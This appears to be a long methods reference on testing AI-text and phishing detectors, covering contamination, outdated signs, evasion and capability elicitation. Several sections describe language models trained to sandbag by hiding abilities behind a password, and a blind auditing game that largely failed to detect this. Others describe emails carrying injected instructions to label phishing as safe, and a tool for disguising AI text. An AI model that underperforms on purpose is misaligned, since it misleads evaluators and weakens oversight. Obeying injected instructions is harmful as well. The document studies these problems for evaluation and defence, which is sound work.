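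$$c = \mu \times (\text{share of answers that agree with the majority}) \times \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

Suppose the five versions give confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the first answers "human-written" while the other four answer "AI". The average confidence is 0.8, the agreement is 0.8 and the last factor is about 0.85, so the adjusted confidence is 0.54. It is sensible for disagreement to lower the confidence, but the system then chooses the answer of the version whose confidence was closest to 0.54. That is the first version, so the final answer is "human-written", although four of the five versions answered "AI". Because the adjustment can only lower the average, the system tends to choose the answer of the least confident version whenever the answers differ.

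AGENT-X averaged about 86% accuracy on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 texts across news, stories and biomedical answers. The best competing method averaged 83% on GPT-3.5 and 68% on GPT-4. However, on news by GPT-3.5, the statistical detector Fast-DetectGPT scored 95% and AGENT-X 90%. The competing methods needed thresholds, which Li and colleagues set using a separate collection of text by a much older and smaller model. This may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

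These comparisons don't show how much the guidelines contributed, because AGENT-X differs from the other detectors in almost every respect. A test of the guidelines would keep the model, number of prompts and voting procedure the same, but replace each guideline with a plain question. The accuracy figures also don't show how many honest students the system would flag.

### How signs go out of date

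In August 2025, volunteers at WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group that finds and repairs AI-written text on Wikipedia, published a guide to its signs. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* quoted early examples such as "stands as a testament" and "plays a vital role". The volunteers keep revising the guide, and a copy of Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* from late October 2026 groups overused words by period:

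| Period | Main model | Some of the words | Words listed | Carried over from the previous period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | GPT-4 | delve, tapestry, testament | 19 | – |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o | align with, fostering, showcasing | 12 | 7 |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | GPT-5 | emphasizing, enhance, highlighting | 4 | 4 |
| Since mid-2026 | GPT-6 | dependable, quietly, steady | 13 | 0 |

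None of the 13 words listed for GPT-6 was on the list for GPT-5, and only "foster" had appeared in any form on an earlier list. The guide that Russell and colleagues compiled includes 12 of the 19 words for GPT-4 but only three of the 13 for GPT-6. A tester who reused the guide today would give the model a description of AI writing from about two years ago.

The periods are approximate and rest partly on what volunteers have noticed on one website. Other companies' models show different patterns. According to the same page, xAI's Grok still overused "underscore" in 2026, long after the word had stopped being typical of ChatGPT.

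Punctuation has been an even less consistent sign. In Russell and colleagues' study, experienced readers associated dashes with human writers. By October 2025, Wikipedia's guide had an entry on the em dash, though it added that nobody was "claiming that only AI uses them" (quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia*, 2025). The October 2026 copy describes GPT-6 as using shorter sentences and many more full stops and commas. A list that counts dashes as a sign of AI could therefore have been wrong in 2024, useful in 2025 and less useful in 2026.

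Wikipedia's guide cites research suggesting that people are picking up words from language models in their speech and writing. If more people start to write "showcase", treating it as a sign of AI writing will lead to more false accusations, even if models use the word as often as before.

Some current signs of AI writing are lost when a model receives only plain text. As of October 2026, the most common signs on Wikipedia included leftover Markdown (the formatting code chatbots use for bold text and headings) and the notes editors attach to their changes. A tester who strips the formatting and pastes in only the article removes both.

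A prompt without a list also becomes outdated, because a model's knowledge of AI writing stops with its training data. A model trained in 2024 can't have been trained on discussions of GPT-6's style. This may be the best reason to add an up-to-date list, which could describe habits that an older detector had no chance to learn. Neither study above tested whether such a list helps. Researchers could test this by giving an older model lists from several dates and trying each list on text from several generations of models, with the same human-written articles throughout.

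### When writers use the list

People who want to hide their use of AI can also read a public list. In January 2026, a developer released Humanizer, a set of instructions for AI assistants to remove the patterns in Wikipedia's guide from a text. *Contextuality and Contradictions*, a study of how people identify AI writing, reports that more than 63,400 people had bookmarked Humanizer on the code-sharing site GitHub by November (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026). We don't know how many of them use it.

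Wikipedia's volunteers had foreseen this problem in their guide. They ask editors not to treat the signs themselves as what needs fixing, because rewording AI text can make it harder to detect while leaving its false claims and invented references in place.

The fifth batch in Russell and colleagues' study gives some idea of the possible effect. GPTZero caught 77% of ordinary o1-pro articles but 47% of those written with the guide. Binoculars' share fell from 73% to 7%, while Pangram still caught 90%. But the two batches covered different subjects, and o1-pro also received sample articles and detailed advice, so the guide wasn't the only cause. Humanizer may also be less effective because it edits existing text. When Russell and colleagues tried this, the result was less convincing than having o1-pro avoid the signs from the start.

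A public list of signs can still catch people who don't try to hide their use of AI. Testers therefore need to report results for ordinary and deliberately disguised AI text separately, because an average depends mostly on how much of each kind the test contains.

### Students and editors name opposite signs

In 2026, Morgenstern and colleagues compared Wikipedia editors with high school students and undergraduates in Vermont. They collected 11,882 tags that editors had placed on pages they suspected of containing AI text. About half of the tags included a reason. For the students, they used 74 surveys with open questions about what makes writing seem AI-generated.

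The students most consistently named neutrality as a sign of AI writing. They described the writing as "unemotional" and "soulless", with a "refusal to commit to an opinion". The editors most consistently named the opposite, such as a "promotional tone" or text that was "too enthusiastic".

Morgenstern and colleagues argue that both groups were reacting to writing that didn't fit its setting. A neutral tone seems odd from a friend in a personal conversation, and so does gushing praise in an encyclopedia article. People often used "too" and "overly" in their answers, which supports this explanation. Many objected to too much of some quality for the occasion, such as formality in a text message or praise in an article about a railway station.

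The library notice from the start of this reference is polite, neutral and free of mistakes, so a tester using the students' signs would suspect that AI wrote it, but one using the editors' signs would not. An enthusiastic newsletter from the same library would get the opposite result. A person could have written both without AI, so a list needs testing on human writing of the kind it will be used on.

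The students also disagreed about the signs. Some said AI writing was flowery and others said it was plain, and they were split on whether errors or a lack of errors suggested AI. Still, over 90% thought they could recognize AI writing at least sometimes. Wikipedia's guide lists several of the students' signs, including perfect grammar, bland prose and formal language, as ineffective.

The study didn't check whether any of the suspected texts were AI-written, so it is evidence about which signs people use rather than how well those signs work. The student sample was also small and local. In the Wikipedia data, three editors placed about 70% of the tags, so the data mostly reflect the judgment of a few people.

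The editors' reasons became less informative between December 2025 and September 2026. The share that named a feature of the text fell from about 80% to under 20%. Editors increasingly just cited Wikipedia's guide or, from July, the noticeboard where they discuss suspected AI text.

The guide also narrowed the words that editors used. The researchers measured this with Heaps' law, which relates the number of different words *V* in a collection to its total number of words *N*:

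$$V = K N^{\beta}$$

Here *K* and *β* are constants fitted to the data, and a higher *β* means that the number of different words grows faster as the text gets longer. *β* was 0.44 for reasons that cited the guide and 0.60 for the others. Doubling the amount of text would therefore increase the number of different words by about 36% in the first group and 52% in the second.

Editors add signs to the guide from the pages they tag, then use the guide to justify further tags. If a tester gave a model the same guide and scored it against those tags, the model could do well by applying the list as the editors did, even where the editors were wrong. Labels for such a test have to come from knowing how each text was produced, as in Russell and colleagues' study, where the researchers generated the AI articles themselves.

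## Checking whether the model has already seen the answers

Correct labels are of little use if the model has seen them before the test. This can happen in four ways, and leaving the list of signs out of the prompt prevents only one of them.

| Route of contamination | Case from the tests described here | Does a no-list prompt prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The training data included the test items | Models recognised emails from the Enron collection | No |
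| The prompt contains signs or examples drawn from the test items | Nicklas and colleagues took example passages from the phishing emails in their own test | Yes |
| The model judges several items in one conversation | Heiding and colleagues reset their models after each email to avoid this | No |
| Someone publishes the test or a list, and developers train later models on it | Eilertsen and colleagues put their 100 test emails on GitHub | No |

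Carry-over within a conversation is the easiest to prevent. If a tester pastes 20 emails into one chat, the model can compare each email with the earlier ones, and it may be less likely to give the same answer ten times in a row. Any comments the tester makes on the model's answers also reveal some of the labels. Starting a new conversation for each email prevents this, as long as the chat service doesn't carry over memories from previous ones. Eilertsen and colleagues sent every email in its own prompt for this reason.

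Anyone can check the 100 emails on GitHub, but a model trained after their release may have seen them. Heiding and colleagues kept their data confidential, which protects it from later training but prevents outsiders from inspecting it. Running a test also sends the test data to the model's developer. According to *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, OpenAI says it does not by default train on data submitted through its API, though it may keep the data for up to 30 days. A tester who uses an ordinary chat window should check what its settings allow.

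### Emails that the models recognised

In early experiments by Eilertsen and colleagues, the Enron emails that models recognised were ones that mentioned the company or its products. All the legitimate emails came from the Enron collection, so recognising an email as Enron's was enough to classify it as legitimate.

Removing and replacing these emails was sensible, but it only dealt with the cases the researchers could see. They had asked the models for a short justification, which could mention Enron. If a model returns only a label, its recognition of an email could go unnoticed, and even a justification may omit it.

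Heiding and colleagues had a similar concern about phishing. Some of their 53 ordinary phishing emails came from a 2007 collection, and others from a public archive at Berkeley. The archive presents its emails as examples of phishing, so a model trained on it could have learned each email together with its label.

Heiding and colleagues argue that memorisation was probably not the main way the models detected phishing, because Claude did worse on these older emails than on new AI-written ones. If Claude had relied on memorisation alone, it should have done better on the older emails. But the two groups differ in much more than age, and Claude might have caught even fewer of the older emails if it had never seen any of them. GPT-4o, unlike Claude, did best on the ordinary phishing, which could be due to memorisation or to the cruder writing of many old scams.

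Breaking the results down by source would help show whether the models had memorised the emails. The ordinary phishing also included emails from one researcher's inbox, which are much less likely to have been in any training data. If the models did equally well on those and on the 2007 emails, memorisation would be a less likely explanation for their performance. The researchers recommend that future tests use only phishing from after 2025.

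### Collections that give away the label

When phishing and legitimate emails come from different collections, as they did in Eilertsen and colleagues' study, a model that has never seen the test can still guess the label from an email's age, subject or format.

In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) tested their classifiers on later emails than the ones they trained them on. But their legitimate emails all came from Enron and dated from 1997 to 2002, while their phishing emails dated from 2005 to 2024. A program that could only tell whether an email was written before 2003 would have classified every email correctly. The researchers removed numbers, which hides explicit dates, but the names of products, people and companies can still reveal the period. Kuikel and colleagues similarly combined Enron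 emails with phishing from 2015 to 2024.

*MeAJOR Corpus* (2025), which describes a dataset assembled from several public sources, warns that the labels "phishing" and "benign" can also mean different things in different datasets, and that researchers often use spam collections to study phishing. Eilertsen and colleagues took some of the phishing in their test from one such collection, Ling-Spam, although they checked the labels by hand.

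Shortcuts, such as treating old emails as legitimate, are most dangerous for a classifier trained on the same collections, because training rewards it for finding them. A few labelled examples in a prompt can also reveal them. A model with a no-list prompt can't learn these shortcuts from the test, so it is better protected unless it recognises the collection. It will still score better if the test is too easy. Internal messages between colleagues at an energy company don't look much like phishing, so a low false positive rate on them is little evidence of a low rate on bank notices and delivery updates.

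Researchers can also create a shortcut when they fill in missing information. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, built and later revised a dataset called PhishFuzzer. Many of the public emails they started from had no full links or attachment names, so they had a language model invent them. Their rules allowed only lookalike or made-up domains in phishing emails, but allowed real ones in legitimate emails. Adding senders, links and attachments to the prompt cut the number of legitimate emails that Gemini 3.1 Pro called phishing from 398 to 215. The domain rule may explain some of that improvement, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because overall accuracy seemed to improve more for emails from private inboxes, whose originals had genuine links and senders.

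A tester can look for shortcuts by training a simple classifier on features that shouldn't matter, such as length, formatting and year. If it predicts the labels well, the phishing and legitimate emails differ in ways unrelated to phishing. The tester can fix this by collecting both kinds of email from the same period, and preferably on the same subjects.

### Searching for the test in the training data

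The most direct check for memorised items is an overlap search. The tester lowercases each email, removes punctuation and splits the text into overlapping runs of perhaps a dozen words, then searches the training data for each run. A single match might be a stock phrase such as an unsubscribe notice, but a match over several sentences is hard to explain by chance.

Few testers can search a model's training data for their test emails, because developers rarely release it. They can search the web and the well-known public collections instead. A match there shows only that the model could have trained on the email. Finding no match doesn't prove that the email is new to the model, because pages disappear and developers also buy or license private data. An overlap search also misses reworded copies. It is still useful within the test itself, where it can find near-identical emails from one campaign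 and worked examples that closely resemble a test item.

A tester who doesn't have the training data can give the model the first half of an email, ask for the exact continuation and compare the result with the real ending. The ending has to contain details that are hard to guess. If the first half of a library notice stopped at "To avoid a late fee, please", many models would continue with something about renewing the book. Reproducing an exact reference number or an unusual name would be much stronger evidence that the model had seen the email. Running the same check on newly written emails, which the model hasn't seen, shows how much it can guess.

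An exact completion is good evidence that the text was in the training data, but a failed one is weak evidence that it wasn't. A model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it word for word, and it may refuse to reproduce a scam or someone's private email. Even an exact completion of an email doesn't show that the email's label was in the training data.

Some services provide the word probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Surprisingly low perplexity may mean the email was in the training data, though stock phrases also have low perplexity. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) cites many papers on detecting training data, including "Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?"

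Mislabelled emails can also help show whether a model has memorised a collection's labels, because a model that has may repeat the mistakes. Toth and colleagues found that an email labelled as phishing in the public Nazario collection was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Gemini 3.1 Pro called all seven versions of the email spam when given only the subject and body, and legitimate when also given the sender, links and attachments. One email is weak evidence, but a tester who finds ten such errors could check whether a model's answers match the wrong labels more often than a careful reader's would.

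### Comparing emails from before and after the cut-off

A model's training data contains nothing, or almost nothing, from after its training cut-off. If the model scores lower on emails written after that date, it may have seen the older ones in training, which is called contamination. But phishing also changes over time, so the newer emails may be harder.

A second model can help separate the two explanations. In this invented example, Model A has a cut-off at the end of June 2025. The tester collects 200 phishing emails from the first half of 2025 and 200 from the second half. Model B is older, with a cut-off at the end of 2024, so both groups are new to it.

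| Invented results | Caught, January–June 2025 | Caught, July–December 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 184 of 200 (92%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 12 points |
| Model B | 156 of 200 (78%) | 144 of 200 (72%) | 6 points |

Model B's results fell by six points although it can't have memorised either group, which suggests that the later emails were harder. Subtracting this from Model A's fall gives an estimate of what contamination might have added:

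$$(92 - 80) - (78 - 72) = 6 \text{ points}$$

With 200 emails in each group, the fall of 12 points has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so it's probably real. The margin for the remaining 6 points is about 11 if we treat the two models' results as independent, so contamination could account for as many as 17 points or none. Four times as many emails would halve the margin to about 5.

The tester should make the same comparison for legitimate emails. If Model A also flagged fewer of those in the later period, it may just have become less likely to flag emails in general.

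Even a large and reliable difference wouldn't prove that the model had memorised particular emails. Model A's training data may include news reports about the scams of early 2025 but none about later ones, which would give it real knowledge that goes out of date. The comparison can also miss contamination, because scammers reuse old templates, and an email sent after the cut-off may be a near-copy of one from years before. Published cut-off dates are approximate, and developers may add newer material in later stages of training.

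Toth and colleagues compared how models did on 3,000 emails from public collections and 300 that volunteers had submitted from their own inboxes. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, did significantly worse on the private emails, which the researchers interpret as "strong symptoms of data contamination". Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, did about equally well on both sets when it saw only the subject and body, which suggests that the private emails weren't harder for every model.

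There are other possible explanations for Qwen's result. The models had to choose between phishing, spam and legitimate, and most of their mistakes were spam emails that they called legitimate. If the public collections and the volunteers defined spam differently, accuracy could differ without any memorisation. Gemini may also have classified difficult emails more accurately because it is the stronger model. Qwen still did worse on the private emails after a language model had reworded the emails. If Qwen had relied on remembering the exact text of the public emails, rewording should have removed much of its advantage on them.

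### Rewording emails and writing new ones

Rewording tests whether a score depends on exact wording. The tester changes an email's phrasing, names and numbers but keeps the request, the story and every sign of phishing, then checks that the label is still correct. If a model does much better on the original emails than on the reworded ones, it may have memorised the originals.

Rewording phishing emails can test whether a model has memorised them only if the signs of phishing stay the same. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) had a language model reword phishing emails and told it to remove common warning signs. Detection fell for ordinary spam filters, trained classifiers and five language models. The drop in detection is useful evidence about evasion, but it can't show memorisation, because the reworded emails also contained less evidence of phishing.

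Toth and colleagues produced six versions of each email, in three lengths and with either well-known or invented organisations. Qwen did worse on these versions than on the originals, while Gemini did as well or slightly better. Changes this large could lower a model's performance even if it had not memorised the originals. Comparing the drop for public and private emails would be more informative, because memorisation should cause a larger drop for the public ones, while awkward rewriting should affect both.

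Using newly written emails avoids old training data more completely. Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, made a dataset for an imaginary company called Nebulon. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write emails in pairs, one phishing and one legitimate, about the same workplace situation, such as a payroll change. The researchers reviewed each pair before requesting the next and rewrote emails that were too easy or too repetitive. Some legitimate emails contain links, deadlines or generic greetings, so none of these features identifies an email as phishing.

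The matched pairs make it much harder to use the subject as a shortcut. But some of the examples the researchers gave ChatGPT were derived from Enron emails, so the new set may contain some old material. The legitimate emails are also invented, so a model that does well on them could still raise many false alarms in a real company. Now that the dataset is public, it can enter the training data of later models.

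Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) found in *E-PhishGen* that detectors did much worse on their new dataset of AI-written emails than on existing datasets. According to Toth and colleagues, accuracy fell by up to 40 percentage points for traditional classifiers trained on the older collections. Those classifiers hadn't been trained on the new style of writing, so the drop doesn't show that a general language model would also do worse on the new emails.

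Real emails are better still, if a tester can get them. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* used 3.8 million phishing emails reported over 13 months to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition. A source like this can supply phishing emails sent after any model's training cut-off. But it has no legitimate emails, and pairing it with an old public collection of them would again let a model tell the two kinds apart by age.

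### Marker strings and restricted access

Anyone who publishes a test can put the same long, random string of characters, often called a canary string, in every file. Developers can then search for the string and exclude those files from training. If a model can later complete the string from its first few characters, its training data almost certainly included some document that contained it.

That document could be a discussion of the test rather than the test itself. More importantly, the method works only if developers look for the string and everyone who copies the emails keeps it. Someone who uploads just the subject lines, bodies and labels to another site removes the protection. The string also doesn't protect emails that were public before the test existed.

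Password protection blocks automated collection more reliably than a marker does. A tester can combine the two by publishing a few sample emails with a marker, giving other researchers the rest on request, and keeping a small group private. If a later model does much better on the published emails than on equally difficult private ones, the published emails were probably in its training data.

### Adding reworded, translated and manipulative emails

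A test set can be too narrow even if it avoids contamination. Hasan and colleagues tried three ways to broaden a test set in their 2025 framework, LLM-PEA, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3.

The researchers asked GPT-4o to rewrite 200 phishing emails that all three models had caught, using professional language and better grammar. After they removed refusals and damaged texts, 189 remained. Grok-3 still caught every one, GPT-4o missed a few, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed about one in eight. The models had caught nearly all the originals when tested again, so random variation can't explain most of Claude's misses. But the selection favored easy emails, so the results don't show how many reworded emails the models would miss in general.

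The second group contained prompt injections with instructions to label the email as safe. Hasan and colleagues counted every missed email as a successful attack, including emails the model might have missed without the injection. Grok-3 caught 88% of the phishing emails that contained an injected instruction. Its accuracy on the balanced set, without injections, was also 88%, so the instruction may have had little or no effect.

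When the researchers added instructions to the reworded emails, the share that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 missed fell to about a quarter of what it had been. A command to call an email safe is suspicious in itself, so the instructions probably helped the models spot the phishing. The conclusion that attacks succeeded 10% to 40% of the time is hard to reconcile with these results, because no attack got more than about 13% of the phishing past any model.

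To measure the effect of an instruction, a tester should submit each email with the instruction, without it, and with a harmless sentence of the same length in its place. The tester should do the same with legitimate emails. Otherwise, a model could do well by flagging anything that looks like an instruction, which would cause false alarms on ordinary mail. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model searched emails for text meant to manipulate other models. The model flagged about 4% of 6,622 Enron emails, though nobody at Enron could have been trying to fool a language model.

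For the multilingual test, Hasan and colleagues translated emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. All three models flagged more legitimate emails in these languages than in English. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest false positive rate in English, about 2%, but averaged 24% in the others. Each language had only nine phishing emails, so one email changes the detection rate by 11 points, and we can't tell whether translation affected how much phishing the models caught. Translation may also have made some legitimate emails seem odd, such as an American company's newsletter in Bangla. A fairer test would use emails originally written in each language, with labels checked by fluent readers.

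Neither LLM-PEA nor the study by Afane and colleagues used models from 2026, and no one seems to have published a repeat of either with such models. The methods are easy to reuse, but the error rates are probably out of date.

Results for each kind of email belong in separate rows, as they do for ordinary and disguised AI text. Several versions of one email don't count as several independent emails. Toth and colleagues therefore report the share of original emails for which the model gets all seven versions right. A model that makes one mistake in every set of seven would be 86% accurate but score zero on this measure. Given only the subject and body, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61% and Qwen 53%, mostly because both had trouble telling spam from legitimate mail.

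### Contamination in a major coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software. After OpenAI released it in August 2024, it became a standard way to compare leading models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

The problems in SWE-bench Verified and their solutions were public from the start, because they came from the history of 12 open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. One required a setting that the problem description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a setting with exactly that name.

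OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with a more thorough form of the completion check. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description and the solution and had 15 turns to draw memorized details out of the tested model. It could change its questions after each answer and write the beginning of the tested model's reply. A judge model rated how much new detail appeared in each answer. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

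All three models reproduced the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so from only the problem's identification number. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it didn't report what share of problems was affected or estimate how much contamination raised the scores.

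Besides contamination, OpenAI found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, all of which one of its earlier models often failed to solve. The flaws were mainly automatic tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that has memorised the original solution can hide these flaws by passing tests that reject other correct solutions. The mislabelled email in the Nazario collection could have the same effect, because only a model that gave the same wrong label would be marked correct.

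A phishing test is harder to audit this way because a model has an even chance of guessing whether an email is phishing, whereas it is very unlikely to guess several exact lines of program code. The tester therefore has to look for memorised text, and can only infer from the scores whether the model also learned the label.

OpenAI recommended protecting published tests with passwords, using marker strings strictly, and writing more tests in private. It also suggested a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. The best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and OpenAI has since audited the benchmark as well.

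## Testing for the most a model can do

A plain prompt can make a model's score too low, which is a more serious mistake in a test for misuse than the inflated scores that contamination usually causes. If a developer asks a new model in one sentence to write a phishing email and gets a clumsy result, a scammer might still get a better one by rewording the request, supplying examples, letting the model look things up or paying for further training.

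Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines elicitation as trying to find the score that represents the full capabilities someone could reach with an amount of extra work "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". This work includes better prompts, further training and more computing time per answer.

The paper gives an example of a first score that was far too low. Glazunov and Brand (2024) raised results on CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, by up to 20 times with changes that included giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. If the benchmark's scores can't exceed 100%, the first score in the twentyfold case was at most 5%, and anyone who had released the model because of that score would have badly underestimated what it could do.

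Elicitation has no natural end point, because there is always another way to improve a score. A cautious developer could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but Google DeepMind suggests in its paper that this would probably be excessive and calls the right amount of effort "an open question".

### What a rise in score shows at each step

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well with the prompt it receives. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well, and a prompt isn't reasonable if it effectively provides the ability. The paper's example is translating single French words into English. Asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in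 a French-English dictionary is not.

In a phishing test, asking the model for a fraud analyst's opinion prompts it to use what it already knows, while giving it a list of the fake domains in the test set supplies the answers. A general list of signs falls somewhere in between.

**Clearer wording**, such as priming, is the easiest step. If the new wording adds no information about the answers and the false positive rate stays the same, a large rise in the detection rate is good evidence that the model could already do the task.

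Small rises in score are weaker evidence. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried sixteen system prompts (standing instructions placed before the question) on several models. Some of the prompts, such as Bible verses, had nothing to do with the tasks. These sometimes raised scores about as much as serious prompts did, even for models that weren't hiding any ability. A tester who tries many prompts should therefore include a few irrelevant ones to see how large a rise they can produce.

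Examples can clarify the task or teach the model something new, and swapping their labels helps the tester tell which they did. That check doesn't work when the model has to write an email, because the example emails have no labels to swap. The tester can instead compare the new email with the examples. If it repeats their story and structure, the score partly measures the skill of whoever wrote the examples.

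If a model can use **tools**, such as a service that looks up a domain's registration date, its detection rate measures what the model and the tool can do together. That is the right measure if an attacker or a defender would have the same tool, but a higher rate isn't evidence that the model knew more than its first score suggested. The tester can check how much of the rise comes from the model's skill in using the tool by pasting the lookup result into the prompt instead. If the score rises by as much as it did with the tool, the information accounts for the gain.

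**Repeated attempts** help most when someone can pick out the successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 10% chance of writing a convincing email on each attempt, it has about a 65% chance of writing at least one in ten attempts. A scammer can read all ten and send the best, so a test of one attempt would understate the danger. The same calculation is meaningless for detection. A program that guesses at random between two answers would be right at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time, but nobody would know which answer to trust. The tester therefore has to combine the answers by a rule fixed in advance, such as a majority vote.

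**Further training**, or fine-tuning, is the most powerful step and the hardest to interpret. It adjusts the model itself, using examples of good answers or rewards for correct ones. Taylor and colleagues trained models on a single example of a won game of tic-tac-toe, and most then scored close to 100%. But the training had given them the answer, because their opponent always played the same way and they could win every time by repeating the moves in the example.

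Three checks can help show whether training brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. The tester can see whether very few examples are enough, since a handful is unlikely to teach a difficult skill. They can test the model on material that shares no shortcuts with the training examples. They can also give the same training to a model known to lack the ability and see whether it improves as much. None of these checks is conclusive. For example, a model that learns a new skill quickly may also need few examples.

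When the aim is to estimate danger, it matters less whether training taught the model a new ability or brought out one it already had. If a scammer could teach a model to write convincing phishing with an afternoon's training, the risk is real even if the model lacked the ability before. The distinction matters more when a tester wants to know what the model can do without further training, or suspects that someone has deliberately hidden an ability.

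### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Testers normally don't know a model's limit, so they can't tell whether they have reached it. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by training models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so researchers can try to recover that ability without the password and see how close they get.

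They hid models' abilities in programming, mathematics, answering multiple-choice questions and criticising code. For tasks with long answers, training on one good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information.

A verdict of "phishing" or "legitimate" contains as little information as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, so recovering a hidden ability to detect phishing might also take hundreds of labelled emails. That is enough for a model to learn shortcuts, such as judging an email by the age of the collection it came from, which makes it hard to tell whether training recovered an ability or taught a new one. A full email contains more information than a verdict, so a hidden ability to write phishing emails should be easier to recover from a few examples.

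The quality of the examples mattered a lot. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked models did better than that model but often scored well below what they achieved with the password, no matter how many examples they received. Testers who can't do a task well themselves may therefore underestimate how well a model can do it.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training with rewards, which requires only that someone can recognise a correct answer. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

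These were small models, and the researchers had hidden the abilities with a brief round of extra training, which may be easy to undo. When they trained very small models from the start to hide an ability, recovery still worked but took two to four times as many examples.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made the ability harder to recover by using circuit breaking, a method that changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Prompting could still recover the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only further training could recover it on a programming task. A tester who had tried only prompts would have concluded that the model couldn't program.

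Taylor and colleagues took this further with a blind test. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a second team had to work out which. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. The second team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours, when it could also train the models.

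| Model | Was it hiding an ability? | Testers' confidence that it was, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on security tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

After the first round, the testers were right about only one model. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but the other team had trained Cedar to imitate a real, smaller model so that its mistakes looked honest. The testers also suspected Yew because they expected more from a model of its apparent size, but Yew was a small model padded to look larger. They probably exaggerated their confidence, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to win, but many of their judgements were still wrong.

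Training on one correct example exposed Cedar. The testers ran out of time before they could try the same training on Oak for the security tasks. The researchers tried it after the game, and it raised Oak's score by about 35 points, compared with 13 for the password.

The difference between those two gains shows why a rise after training is hard to interpret. Researchers often express recovery as a share of the hidden gap:

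$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score after elicitation} - \text{locked score}}{\text{score with password} - \text{locked score}}$$

For Oak this is 35/13, or about 270%. Unless the password unlocked only part of what Oak could do, most of the gain was improvement beyond the hidden ability. Models that hid nothing also improved. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which the testers wrongly took as a sign of hiding. A tester without the password would see only the 35-point gain and couldn't tell how much of it was hidden ability.

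Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing deliberate underperformance may be easier than detecting it. They recommend training the model on the task being tested, whatever the reason for a low score. Training on other tasks was less reliable. It raised Cedar's scores on nearly everything but didn't help with Oak, which hid a single ability.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a way to recover a model's hidden abilities without further training. The method sets one component of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly. In eleven locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in accuracy, about as much as fine-tuning did. Accuracy stayed low until the component passed a threshold close to the honest value, which may explain why gentler adjustments failed in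 earlier studies.

Adjusting a component that the researchers had identified with school science questions also recovered knowledge that the model was withholding in a different field. But the right component to adjust depended on whether they had caused the underperformance by prompting, fine-tuning or rewards. A tester who doesn't know why a model underperforms might therefore adjust the wrong one.

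Methods of this kind need some honest behaviour for comparison. A tester with the password could get it from the model, but wouldn't need the method. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) instead uses a simple technique to recover part of the ability and treats the result as a stand-in for honest behaviour.

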